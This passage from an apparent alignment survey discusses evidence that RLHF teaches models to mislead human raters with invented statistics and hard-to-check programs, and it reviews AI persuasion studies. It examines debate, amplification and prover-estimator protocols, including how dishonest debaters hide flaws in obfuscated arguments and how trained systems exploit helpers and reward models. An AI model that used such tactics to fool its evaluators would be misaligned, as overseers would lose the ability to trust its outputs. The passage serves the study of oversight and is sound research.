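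In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to check it and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The reference answers came from people with no time limit, and participants earned more when they were right.

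The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one based on people's ratings of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the output of two language models. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The students did something similar in a pilot study, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

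| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Human error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong output that people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the output was correct. In the first column, people did worse than chance. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before. Between 71% and 90% of participants became less accurate, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

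The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, and people found their invented statistics more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before RLHF. But it passed every test the student wrote, whereas wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first one.

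The reward seems to have caused the problem, because when the team rewarded true correctness instead, the model's accuracy improved and its wrong output misled people far less often. Careful ratings did not prevent it. The specific reward model had learned from people who had unlimited time, yet the human error rate rose most in that experiment. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a network's internal activations. It had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

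The last row of the table matters most for adversarial training. Suppose a search returns 1,000 bad plans and the labellers accept 65.1% of them. Then 651 bad plans enter the training data labelled as good, and retraining teaches the evaluator to rate such plans highly. The evaluator then agrees with its labellers more often, so it would score better on a test against fresh human labels.

The language models in these experiments had only seven billion parameters and learned from a reward, with no instruction to deceive. A stronger optimiser could presumably do more damage. But people with no time limit had settled the reference answers, so part of the failure came from haste. Wen and colleagues did not test how well raters of different abilities would do, or whether feedback more detailed than right or wrong would help. Giving experts a week for each plan should remove some of these errors,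 but labels are already expensive.

### Persuasion about policies

Plans for a health service or a pension system raise political questions as well as factual ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far conversation can shift people's views on such questions. The four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

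The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 contestants and 56 competitive debaters, each of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching, during which they practised against the AI system and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

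| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI system's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI system to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that anyone who lets an optimiser explain its plans to the judges should keep the explanations short. But this precaution only makes the optimiser as persuasive as a coached champion debater, who still moves opinion by nearly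 ten points.

Knowing about the topic gave people limited protection. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and 5.4 points among more knowledgeable ones. The AI systems also changed behaviour as well as opinions. In the final experiment, they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

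None of this shows that the participants' new opinions were worse than their old ones. Somebody who changes her mind about a policy after reading fifteen true and relevant facts has probably improved her judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the shift in agreement, and policy positions have no agreed answer to score that shift against. Persuasion would endanger labelling if an optimiser could move judges as far towards bad plans as towards good ones, and testing that would take a different experiment.

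The evidence about value judgements is therefore indirect. Gaziv and colleagues studied what people see, Wen and colleagues studied questions with known answers, and Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions without asking which were right. To show that a value judgement is wrong, a researcher would need a standard independent of the judgement. One possible standard is whether people still stand by their verdict a month later, after hearing the best case against it. This test would identify judges who had been misled by a clever summary, but it would not help if people had no settled view in the first place.

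### Values outside familiar situations

The commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* fears that human values, like learned functions, fail on unfamiliar inputs. Elsewhere, the commenter suggests that people acquire their values in a narrow range of circumstances, where their judgements mostly make sense, and that outside this range their judgements may be close to random. On this view, the problem is much worse than a few blind spots, because most possible situations lie outside the range and its boundary is unclear.

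Suppose a plan would give everyone a drug that permanently removes grief. Forecasters could agree about its effects on health, work and family life and still not know whether to want it. Everyone's attitude to grief formed in a world where losing someone hurts. A person might approve of the drug one day and be horrified by it the next, depending on which story she had just heard, without getting any facts wrong.

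The next part of the argument concerns two dangers from capable AI systems. The first arises even if the systems sincerely try to help. They might give people new powers faster than moral thinking can adapt, or invent pleasures that some part of human motivation can't resist. They might also respond to people's requests with philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A system that tries to work out what people want most may in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. New technology has always had some effects like these, and the worry is that AI will cause them faster than people learn to handle them.

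The second danger is deliberate manipulation by people or AI systems with other aims. The attacker has an advantage because success is easy to measure by whether the target adopts the new values. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Refusing all outside messages would prevent manipulation, but it would also end the person's moral development. That would be a small loss for people with simple, fixed values but a large one for people who are unsure of their values and want to keep learning.

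Adversarial training runs into trouble when trainers ask for a label even though raters have no settled answer. Suppose that raters score unfamiliar plans essentially at random, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the best familiar plan scores 0.8. Each unfamiliar plan then has only about one chance in 740 of beating the familiar one. But among 10,000 unfamiliar plans, 13 or 14 will beat it on average, and the top score will be close to 0.89. An evaluator that reproduced these labels perfectly would lead the optimiser to a plan that won by luck. Asking each rater again would expose some of this if their answers varied from one occasion to the next, but not if they kept to a random first impression.

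### Whether values can be mistaken

One objection is that the comparison with machine learning fails. An image classifier is wrong when it disagrees with people or with the facts. But a person's values are the ground truth for what is good from that person's point of view, so it is hard to see how they could be wrong about it. If an objective morality exists, AI systems should follow that instead of anyone's values. If none exists, values may be inconsistent or changeable, but it makes no sense to call them mistaken. The objector adds that a person who faces two completely alien situations would probably be indifferent between them, and that a persuasive argument would change her beliefs about them but not her values.

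The commenter concedes that there is no formal account of what a mistaken value is, but appeals to the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child about situations she knows well, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking her brain. Random verdicts about alien situations are more like the effect of the cosmic ray, so it seems wrong to treat them as a person's real values and have a powerful system maximise them. Philosophical reasoning might show how to extend the less arbitrary values to new situations, or establish whether an objective morality exists and what it requires.

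The reply also partly concedes the point about indifference. People seem to apply their values to a mental picture of a situation, and they can't form one if the situation is too strange. But an attacker can also target the way people form that picture. On this account, many ineffective charities succeed because they exploit the part of the mind that estimates how much good a donation does.

Trainers do not have to settle whether values can be mistaken. If a rater prefers plan A on Monday and plan B on Tuesday, the trainers have no reason to record one answer and discard the other, even if they know that her values are the ground truth. People who are asked for a score usually give one, even when they have no view. If raters were truly indifferent to alien plans, every such plan would get the same neutral score, and the optimiser would gain nothing by proposing one.

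Another objection does not account for how long people can take to recognise that their values have misfired. According to this objection, if people can never recognise the situations in which this happens, the problem is hopeless. If they can, their values as a whole are sound, and an AI system that modelled them accurately would be sound too. But a person may recognise an addiction only after ten years of it, and a label that people will retract in ten years still trains the evaluator today.

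A more practical objection is that people can reason slowly and explicitly, and can notice when they are out of their depth. Current image classifiers do neither, and they fail on images very close to those they were trained on. Human reasoning has worked well in environments that our distant ancestors never met. The commenter accepts part of this, since people feel confused when intuition and explicit reasoning conflict, and that confusion is a useful warning. However, both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason towards a conclusion they already want, or people can be so sure of one that they ignore the other. Cults and conspiracy theories show that ordinary people can exploit this, and a superintelligent optimiser would apply far more pressure.

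We also can't trust an aligned AI system to see the danger and avoid it. Some owners won't care about the danger, and their systems may share that attitude. Even a system with a careful owner may face choices that it can't settle alone, and asking about them would risk the influence it wants to avoid. It may be so cautious that it does little of use, or not cautious enough to avoid changing the person it is trying to serve.

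### Four ways to fill the gap

*Idealised reflection* replaces the judgement people give now with the one they would reach after long thought, in safe conditions, with the relevant facts and in discussion with others. This is a natural way to deal with many ordinary errors, since most of us already trust a considered judgement over a hasty one. But it assumes that reflection leads to a definite answer. If the outcome depends on which argument a person hears first, somebody must choose the order, and that choice partly determines the label. The commenter finds it plausible that explicit reasoning eventually converges on correct judgements, but perhaps only for a small fraction of people, and with many errors on the way.

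Even if reflection does converge, nobody can spend a century reflecting on each plan. Someone would have to predict the result, and a learned model that predicts it would be another evaluator, trained without any examples of completed reflection.

*Aggregating many judges* is easier to carry out. It removes errors that differ from one person to the next but strengthens errors that most people share, so it helps only where most judges would be right individually. In one of the experiments by Wen and colleagues, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers. If each judge independently accepted any wrong answer with that probability, a majority vote of three judges would accept 72% of wrong answers, and a majority vote of eleven would accept 85%. The real figures would differ because some wrong answers are more convincing than others.

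An optimiser would look for errors that most judges share. Davis points out that an adversarial example built for one image classifier often fools others, and people seem to share weaknesses too. In the persuasion experiments, the AI systems had a statistically significant lead in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. A vote on a question that nobody's values settle also makes sense only if the average of many unsettled answers means something. Disagreement among judges is still a useful warning that a plan may be unlike familiar ones.

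*Keeping uncertainty over values* means refusing to settle on one value function. The trainers keep several candidates $V_1,\dots,V_k$ with weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, and score a plan by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i V_i(p)$$

Suppose three candidates have equal weight. A strange plan scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 under them, and a familiar plan scores 0.6 under all three. The strange plan has the higher average, 0.63 to 0.60. A more cautious rule, which compares each plan's lowest score, favours the familiar plan, 0.6 to 0.1.

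The approach relies on at least one candidate being roughly right about the strange plan, and on scores from different candidates being comparable. If every new plan looks terrible to some candidate, the cautious rule rejects all of them. Uncertainty is useful while people look for an answer, but they still have to find one. The commenter worries that people who take their uncertainty seriously would fall behind competitors who feel certain.

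The commenter proposes working on *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. The aim is to understand how people make progress on questions such as what is good, and to understand it well enough to find existing errors in human values and extend those values correctly to new situations. With that understanding, a sufficiently powerful AI system might even undo earlier damage to people's values. The proposal assumes that there is a correct way to do philosophy and that people can discover it before they need it.

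The case for starting early is that AI systems could widen the gap between what people can do and their understanding of whether they should do it. Engineers can check ideas by experiment, so developers can use machine learning to advance technology with little risk of going badly astray, but philosophy has no comparable test. Companies also have more reason to pay for technical skill than for philosophical skill. Even if a system appeared to be good at philosophy, people would have trouble telling whether it was helping or misleading them.

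Several critics think that this overrates the difficulty. One expects AI systems to develop a mix of abilities much like people's, because developers train them in a roughly similar way and they can learn from a great deal of philosophical writing. If so, people could first build a system that accepts correction and then work on metaphilosophy with its help. The commenter grants that this could happen, but thinks it would be risky to rely on machines acquiring the ability to do philosophy as people did, because nobody understands how people acquired it.

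A different critic suspects that the proposal confuses uncertainty with indecision. Uncertainty is not knowing the answer to a question that has one, whereas indecision is having to choose among several incompatible ways of reasoning. Following Wittgenstein, the critic holds that philosophy clarifies the options but discovers no further facts about which is right. The critic says most prominent alignment researchers reason in roughly this style, and that if they labelled the training data, the critic would be content with the result.

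This position makes the second failure much easier to understand, but trainers would still have to deal with its consequences. If labels for unfamiliar plans express a choice, whoever labels the data makes that choice for everyone the plans affect, and people who reason differently may fairly object. The labellers would also remain open to persuasion, since an optimiser that can move policy opinions by more than ten points in 15 minutes could presumably influence which way of reasoning they prefer.

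Trainers who cannot wait for an answer could let raters mark the plans that their values don't settle. The evaluator could then learn to abstain on those plans, as models could in the bird-or-bicycle contest. This works only if raters can tell when a plan is unfamiliar. An unfamiliar plan that seemed familiar would still get an ordinary score, and the optimiser would have a strong incentive to find one.

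## Giving the labeller AI assistance

Labellers often make mistakes because they lack time or knowledge. Readers in the experiments by Wen and colleagues had three minutes for a long passage, and a doctor who has never stored vaccines may not know that freezing ruins them. AI systems could do much of the reading and checking. A human labeller with this help is called an *assisted judge*. Researchers hope that assisted judges can label plans that nobody could assess alone. The AI systems might answer parts of the question, point out flaws in the plan or argue with each other in front of the judge.

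### Splitting the question among helpers

*Amplification* breaks a hard question into easier ones. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. A person splits the question into subquestions.
2. An AI system answers each subquestion, splitting it further if necessary.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
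4. Training teaches the system to give that answer directly, so that it can help with harder questions next time.

Because human time is scarce, other models learn to imitate the way the person splits questions and combines answers.

For the plan that stores vaccine at −5 °C, one helper could look up the storage temperature in the plan and another could look up the temperatures the vaccine tolerates. Neither has to understand the whole plan, and a judge who sees the two answers side by side would almost certainly notice the mismatch.

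Amplification assumes that people can split a question so that correct answers to the parts give a correct answer to the whole. This fails if nobody asks how the parts interact. For example, forty helpers might each confirm that a different region can hire enough nurses, even though all forty regions would be hiring the same nurses. Small error rates also compound. If an answer depends on 100 subanswers, each independently right 99% of the time, all of them are right only 37% of the time. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that a single subanswer that exploits a weakness in the system can corrupt the rest of the tree of subanswers.

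### Critics that point out flaws

A trained critic reads a plan and lists its flaws. The judge checks each criticism and labels the plan, and the critic earns a reward for criticisms that the judge accepts. The procedure assumes that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find, and that the critic will find one if it exists.

The first assumption is often reasonable. To expose the misleading program that passed every test a student wrote, a critic would only have had to show the student one test that the program failed. In the earlier example, unaided labellers accepted 651 of 1,000 bad plans. If a critic exposed a flaw in 900 of those plans and the labellers accepted the other 100 at the same rate, about 65 would enter the training data labelled as good.

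An AI critic rewarded when the judge accepts its criticisms may learn to invent convincing ones. If the critic reports no flaws, the judge may not be able to tell whether there are none or the critic missed some. Irving and colleagues note that criticisms can also have flaws, as can criticisms of those criticisms. They propose training two AI systems to argue until the judge can decide.

### Debate and what the theory guarantees

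In the basic version of debate, two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie to the judge than to refute a lie.

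*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large software change, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the calculation and cites a library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation covers a different version from the one in use. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

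A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose a judge can compare any two plans and wants the best of 1,000. Amplification by pairwise comparison needs about ten levels of questions, whereas in a debate one system names a plan and the other wins if it can name a better one.

Irving and colleagues make the idea precise by replacing the judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. In a debate with two statements, the first system wins on question $q$ if

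$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

There must be a statement $x$ that persuades the judge whatever reply $y$ the other system gives. Longer debates add more alternating pairs of "there is" and "for all". Formulas with polynomially many of these alternations can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is a standard result in complexity theory, and it means that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal debate gives the right answer. Without an opponent, a system that has to convince the same kind of judge can only solve problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

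Suppose one system claims there are 78,500 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge can't count them all. The system must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half to split next. After about twenty halvings, the two systems disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

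The theorem assumes optimal play, which may require unlimited computing power. In the example, the opponent has to know which half contains the error. The theorem also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and is suited to the problem. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to establish whether debate works with people. They write that debate "is not designed as a solution to robustness issues".

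"AI safety via debate" tested the method on MNIST digits. Two debaters saw the picture and each committed to a digit, then took turns revealing pixels to a network that could see nothing else. With six random pixels, the network identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to a wrong digit in advance.

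It was essential that the debaters could not lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The effects of a pension reform thirty years from now are similarly hidden, so a debate about them has to end with the judge weighing evidence rather than checking the answer.

### Flaws that neither side can find

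Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics questions, dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, the product of two primes. A fast test proves that this number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it has no factors picks a number $X$ and claims both that there is no factor below $X$ and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factorise RSA-2048 to know which. Whichever claim the honest debater challenges, the dishonest one can divide that range again, and choosing at random will almost certainly miss the factors.

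The honest debater can only tell the judge that there is an error somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the fast test works. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to recognise this particular trick. In the physics debates, they found no clue that distinguished dishonest arguments from honest ones, because honest arguments were also long and depended on every step. Less than half of one honest argument had about 30 parts, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a part for the honest side to win.

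Dishonest debaters do not need to know much to construct such arguments. They choose a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They then support that claim in the same way. After enough steps, they are either defending something true or relying on so many false claims that they can support almost any answer.

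If one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong and nobody knows which, a judge who checks ten random steps finds the error 1% of the time. Checking every step would work, but debate was supposed to make that unnecessary. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust only arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to hold up despite a few errors. They expect amplification to have the same limit. Ordinary expertise has it too, since experts can be justifiably confident of many things without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check.

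*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the honest debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which gives up the main advantage of focusing the debate on one part.

### Prover-estimator debate

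Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) keep the zooming in but change what the opponent has to do. One system, the *prover*, answers the question and argues for its answer. The other, the *estimator*, only states probabilities. A debate runs like this:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely the claim in question is to be true.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
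3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover wins or loses in proportion to the difference, depending on its bet.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that subclaim.
5. In the last round a person judges one small claim, which settles the final bet.

Suppose that the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while also reporting that exactly one is false, so the original claim fails. To gain, the prover would have to find a subclaim for which 90% is clearly wrong. A subclaim picked at random is true nine times out of ten, so the prover gains nothing on average, and the estimator wins without locating the flaw.

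The main theorem compares the prover's expected payoff $R$ in two cases. Let $d$ be the depth of the debate and $\rho$ a number that measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. A prover that can correctly answer every subquestion, and has a sufficiently stable argument, can secure

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to

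$$\mathbb{E}[R]\;\le\;\frac{P(\text{prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as the designer likes if the estimator has enough computing power. Apart from $\eta$, the prover therefore does best by being right as often as possible. The estimator's cost grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

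The main restriction is stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each subclaim has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of being judged wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho=4$. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, one error overturns it and $\rho=10$. In a debate of depth three, the drug argument gives a useful training signal after about $4^3=64$ debates. The ten-subclaim argument needs about $10^3=1{,}000$, which is no better than picking subclaims at random.

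Many good plans resemble the second case. A vaccination campaign needs the right temperature, working refrigerators, trained nurses and accurate records, and a failure in any one of them can ruin it. The protocol may then reject a correct argument for a good plan. This error is safe, but it could make the protocol useless for such plans. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers, later added as authors, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

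The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not how to train one. Its construction needs the true answers at every step, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions.

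The more serious limitation for adversarial training is that the guarantee concerns an average over questions from a fixed distribution. If the prover is right about 99.9% of the plans in that distribution, one label in a thousand is wrong, and an optimiser's search can concentrate on plans like the mislabelled ones. The theorem also treats the person's final judgement as the truth. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists systematic human error as an open problem for this protocol. Irving thinks such error can make debate fail even before training is considered, and mentions that people like to believe new safety schemes might work. An assisted judge labelling plans for safety research would be prone to that error.

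Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, also require an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that a system is not passing up substantial rewards by withholding its best answers. In its summary of the sketch, UK AISI claims that even with this guarantee and good human input, the system would be aligned enough only for "low-stakes contexts", which would not include carrying out a superintelligent system's plans.

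### What the experiments have tested

Several experiments on debate use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The correct answers are known, but the judge either can't read the passage or has limited time. Early results were mixed on whether debate made judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes differences between the experiments that might explain this. In the experiment that found a benefit, judges could not read the passage at all, could question the debaters and decided when to stop. The paper also reports that training models to win debates against copies of themselves made judges more accurate.

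Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in prover-estimator debate on QuALITY. The prover and estimator started from the same one-billion-parameter model. Larger commercial models judged the final claims by majority vote in place of a human. Over up to 100 iterations, Guan and Hou trained the estimator each time to match its probabilities to those verdicts, and updated the prover every fifth iteration to increase its reward. They compared this method with a model that answered directly and with ordinary debate, in which the opponent picks the claim to attack.

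The training failed, with the provers either exploiting weaknesses in the estimator or settling into uninformative debates. Guan and Hou argue that scale is not the only problem, because gradual training may not reach a strategy that is optimal in theory. This is plausible, and it concerns the step that the proof leaves open. But the one-billion-parameter model is very weak by 2026 standards and sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the protocol is hard to implement than that it cannot work.

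These experiments used digits, physics problems and reading questions, which all have answers that researchers can look up or work out. None tested a question of value. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for moral questions. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then measuring whether the bias shrinks as the debate gets longer. Researchers could learn about prejudice this way, but the test would not help a judge whose values don't settle the question, as with the drug that removes grief.

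### When the helpers are the weak point

FAR AI objects that the helpers are also learned models, so a system trained against their verdicts can gain by exploiting their errors, just as it can with an evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates several alignment proposals by the main system's ability to exploit its helper and how much it would gain by doing so.

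| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Assisted judging, including debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that audit a finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

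A system being trained has a strong incentive to fool the helper when the helper's output is the reward. A system that only imitates demonstrations gains little by fooling anything. In amplification by imitation, the helper consults copies of itself. It has reason to avoid questions that would make them fail, but it also knows their weaknesses unusually well. An auditing tool gives no reward, although a system that expects an audit may still try to pass it.

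These ratings are FAR AI's judgements, not measurements. In 2023 the same team estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would.

Irving and colleagues have a partial answer for debate. The two debaters should be about equally strong, and using the same network for both achieves this. A designer could apply the idea to plans by rewarding a copy of the optimiser for exposing flaws in the optimiser's proposals, so that the helper is no weaker than the system it criticises. However, Irving and colleagues also expect human time to be scarce, and propose that a model trained to predict the judge's verdict should decide most debates. That model is another evaluator, and both copies would be searching for statements it overrates.

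Adversarial training also selects for bad plans that the labelling procedure misses, because each round corrects the evaluator only on the bad plans that the assisted judge catches. After many rounds, the missed plans will make up a growing share of the bad plans that still score well, even if the optimiser never interacted with the helpers. Whether repeated human correction can keep up with such errors is a separate dispute, but it can only work for errors that somebody eventually notices.

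### "I don't know" as a label

An assisted judge may not need to be right about every strange plan if it can recognise doubtful ones and answer "I don't know", as models in the bird-or-bicycle contest could decline to classify a picture. An AI helper would imitate human judgement where that judgement is reliable and decline everywhere else. Amplification or debate would then break the declined cases into pieces that people could judge.

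Adam Gleave of FAR AI regards this as the strongest reply to the objection. He answers that detecting adversarial inputs is far from solved, though it is plausibly much easier than full robustness, which he suspects is impossible. The detector's job is simpler because it only has to flag the vaccination plan as odd, not predict that the vaccine will freeze.

Suppose a search produces 10,000 plans, of which 100 are bad plans designed to look good. A detector marks 95 of these as doubtful, along with 990 of the other 9,900. The assisted judge has to examine these 1,085 plans more closely. If each plan takes one expert five working days, a group of 100 experts would need about eleven weeks. The other five bad plans still pass. That may be acceptable with a weak optimiser, but a strong one will look for more plans like those five.

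Debaters need an incentive to admit ignorance. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a system that answers that a question is too hard and successfully defends this answer against its opponent. If it didn't have to defend the answer, a system could win every debate by claiming that nothing is certain. Developers would notice if systems pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss a case where a system should have pleaded ignorance and didn't, if its opponent couldn't show that it should have. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this problem by letting the estimator lower its probabilities when it suspects a flaw that it can't find.

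### A test for a labelling procedure

Anyone relying on an assisted judge can check whether anyone has shown that each part of the procedure works against an optimiser stronger than the judge's AI helpers. The parts include the splitting of the question, the critic, the opposing debater, the detector of doubtful plans and the person who makes the final judgement.

The theorem for prover-estimator debate does not meet this standard, because it gives the estimator somewhat more computing power than the prover. In Guan and Hou's experiment, the estimator had no such advantage and failed against a prover built from the same small model. The MNIST debaters were evenly matched, and the people who debated physics were roughly evenly matched.

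Developers could run a more relevant experiment on software, where hidden tests give reliable answers. A strong model would search for programs that a judge approves, while weaker models help the judge. Developers would measure how many approved programs fail the hidden tests as the gap in strength between the strong model and the helpers grows. A low error rate across a wide gap would be evidence for the procedure on software. It would be much weaker evidence for plans whose value people dispute, since those have no agreed answers to check the judge against.

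## Retraining the evaluator and checking the result

Suppose trainers find a thousand bad plans that the evaluator overrates, label them correctly and retrain the evaluator so that it gives all of them low scores. An optimiser will search for other bad plans that the evaluator still overrates, so the retraining protects people only if it also corrects failures that nobody found.

### Two predictions from 2018

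Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether it would. In their exchange, quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Yudkowsky calls the errors he expects "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but that the learned function gets wrong. He predicts that when people start trying to build general AI with machine learning, every competitive way of learning from labelled examples will have squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He thinks a learning process powerful enough to avoid them would bring a different problem, because unlike gradient descent, it might have aims of its own.

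Christiano thinks adversarial training will probably work if the network and its training data are large enough. As both grow, failures should become rarer and harder to find, until even a new attacker finds none. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently intelligent attacker to succeed against every retrained network. Both views are hard to refute, because Yudkowsky can attribute a failed attack to an attacker that was not intelligent enough, and Christiano can attribute a successful one to a network that was too small. Christiano's claim is also narrower, since he was talking about small changes to natural pictures, while Yudkowsky meant any learned imitation of human judgement. A network that withstood every small pixel change would therefore support Christiano without refuting Yudkowsky.

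The answer may depend on why the errors exist. If they are accidents of training, correcting one wouldn't necessarily affect the others. But an attack on one image classifier often works on another, which would be odd if each classifier had its own accidents. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an alternative explanation by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a classifier only on altered pictures, such as birds altered so that a network would classify them as bicycles, and labelled "bicycle". The classifier did well on ordinary pictures, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to tell birds from bicycles, although people don't notice them. If many failures depend on one such pattern, training on a few of those failures might remove the rest.

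The commenter who raised the problem of labels is less optimistic, and reads the evidence as showing that adversarial training makes a system rely less on particular features but doesn't fix the underlying cause. Experiments on reward models, which are evaluators already in wide use, can test this claim.

### Disagreement between two evaluators as a label

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, which trains a reward model on attacks without human labels. It relies on a second reward model. If the two models score an answer very differently, the answer is probably unlike anything in their training data, and the method assumes that it is bad.

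1. Reinforcement learning trains a language model, the attacker, to write answers that the target reward model rates highly and the second one rates very low.
2. A filter keeps the answers on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
3. The trainers pair each of these with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and label the ordinary answer as the better one.
4. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. The attacker then starts on the new model.

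If $E_1$ is the target's score for an answer $y$ and $E_2$ is the second model's score, the attacker's reward is

$$\begin{cases}E_1(y)-\lambda E_2(y) & \text{if } E_1(y)>T\\[2pt] E_1(y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ is the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that the second line is always worse than the first. The team tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$.

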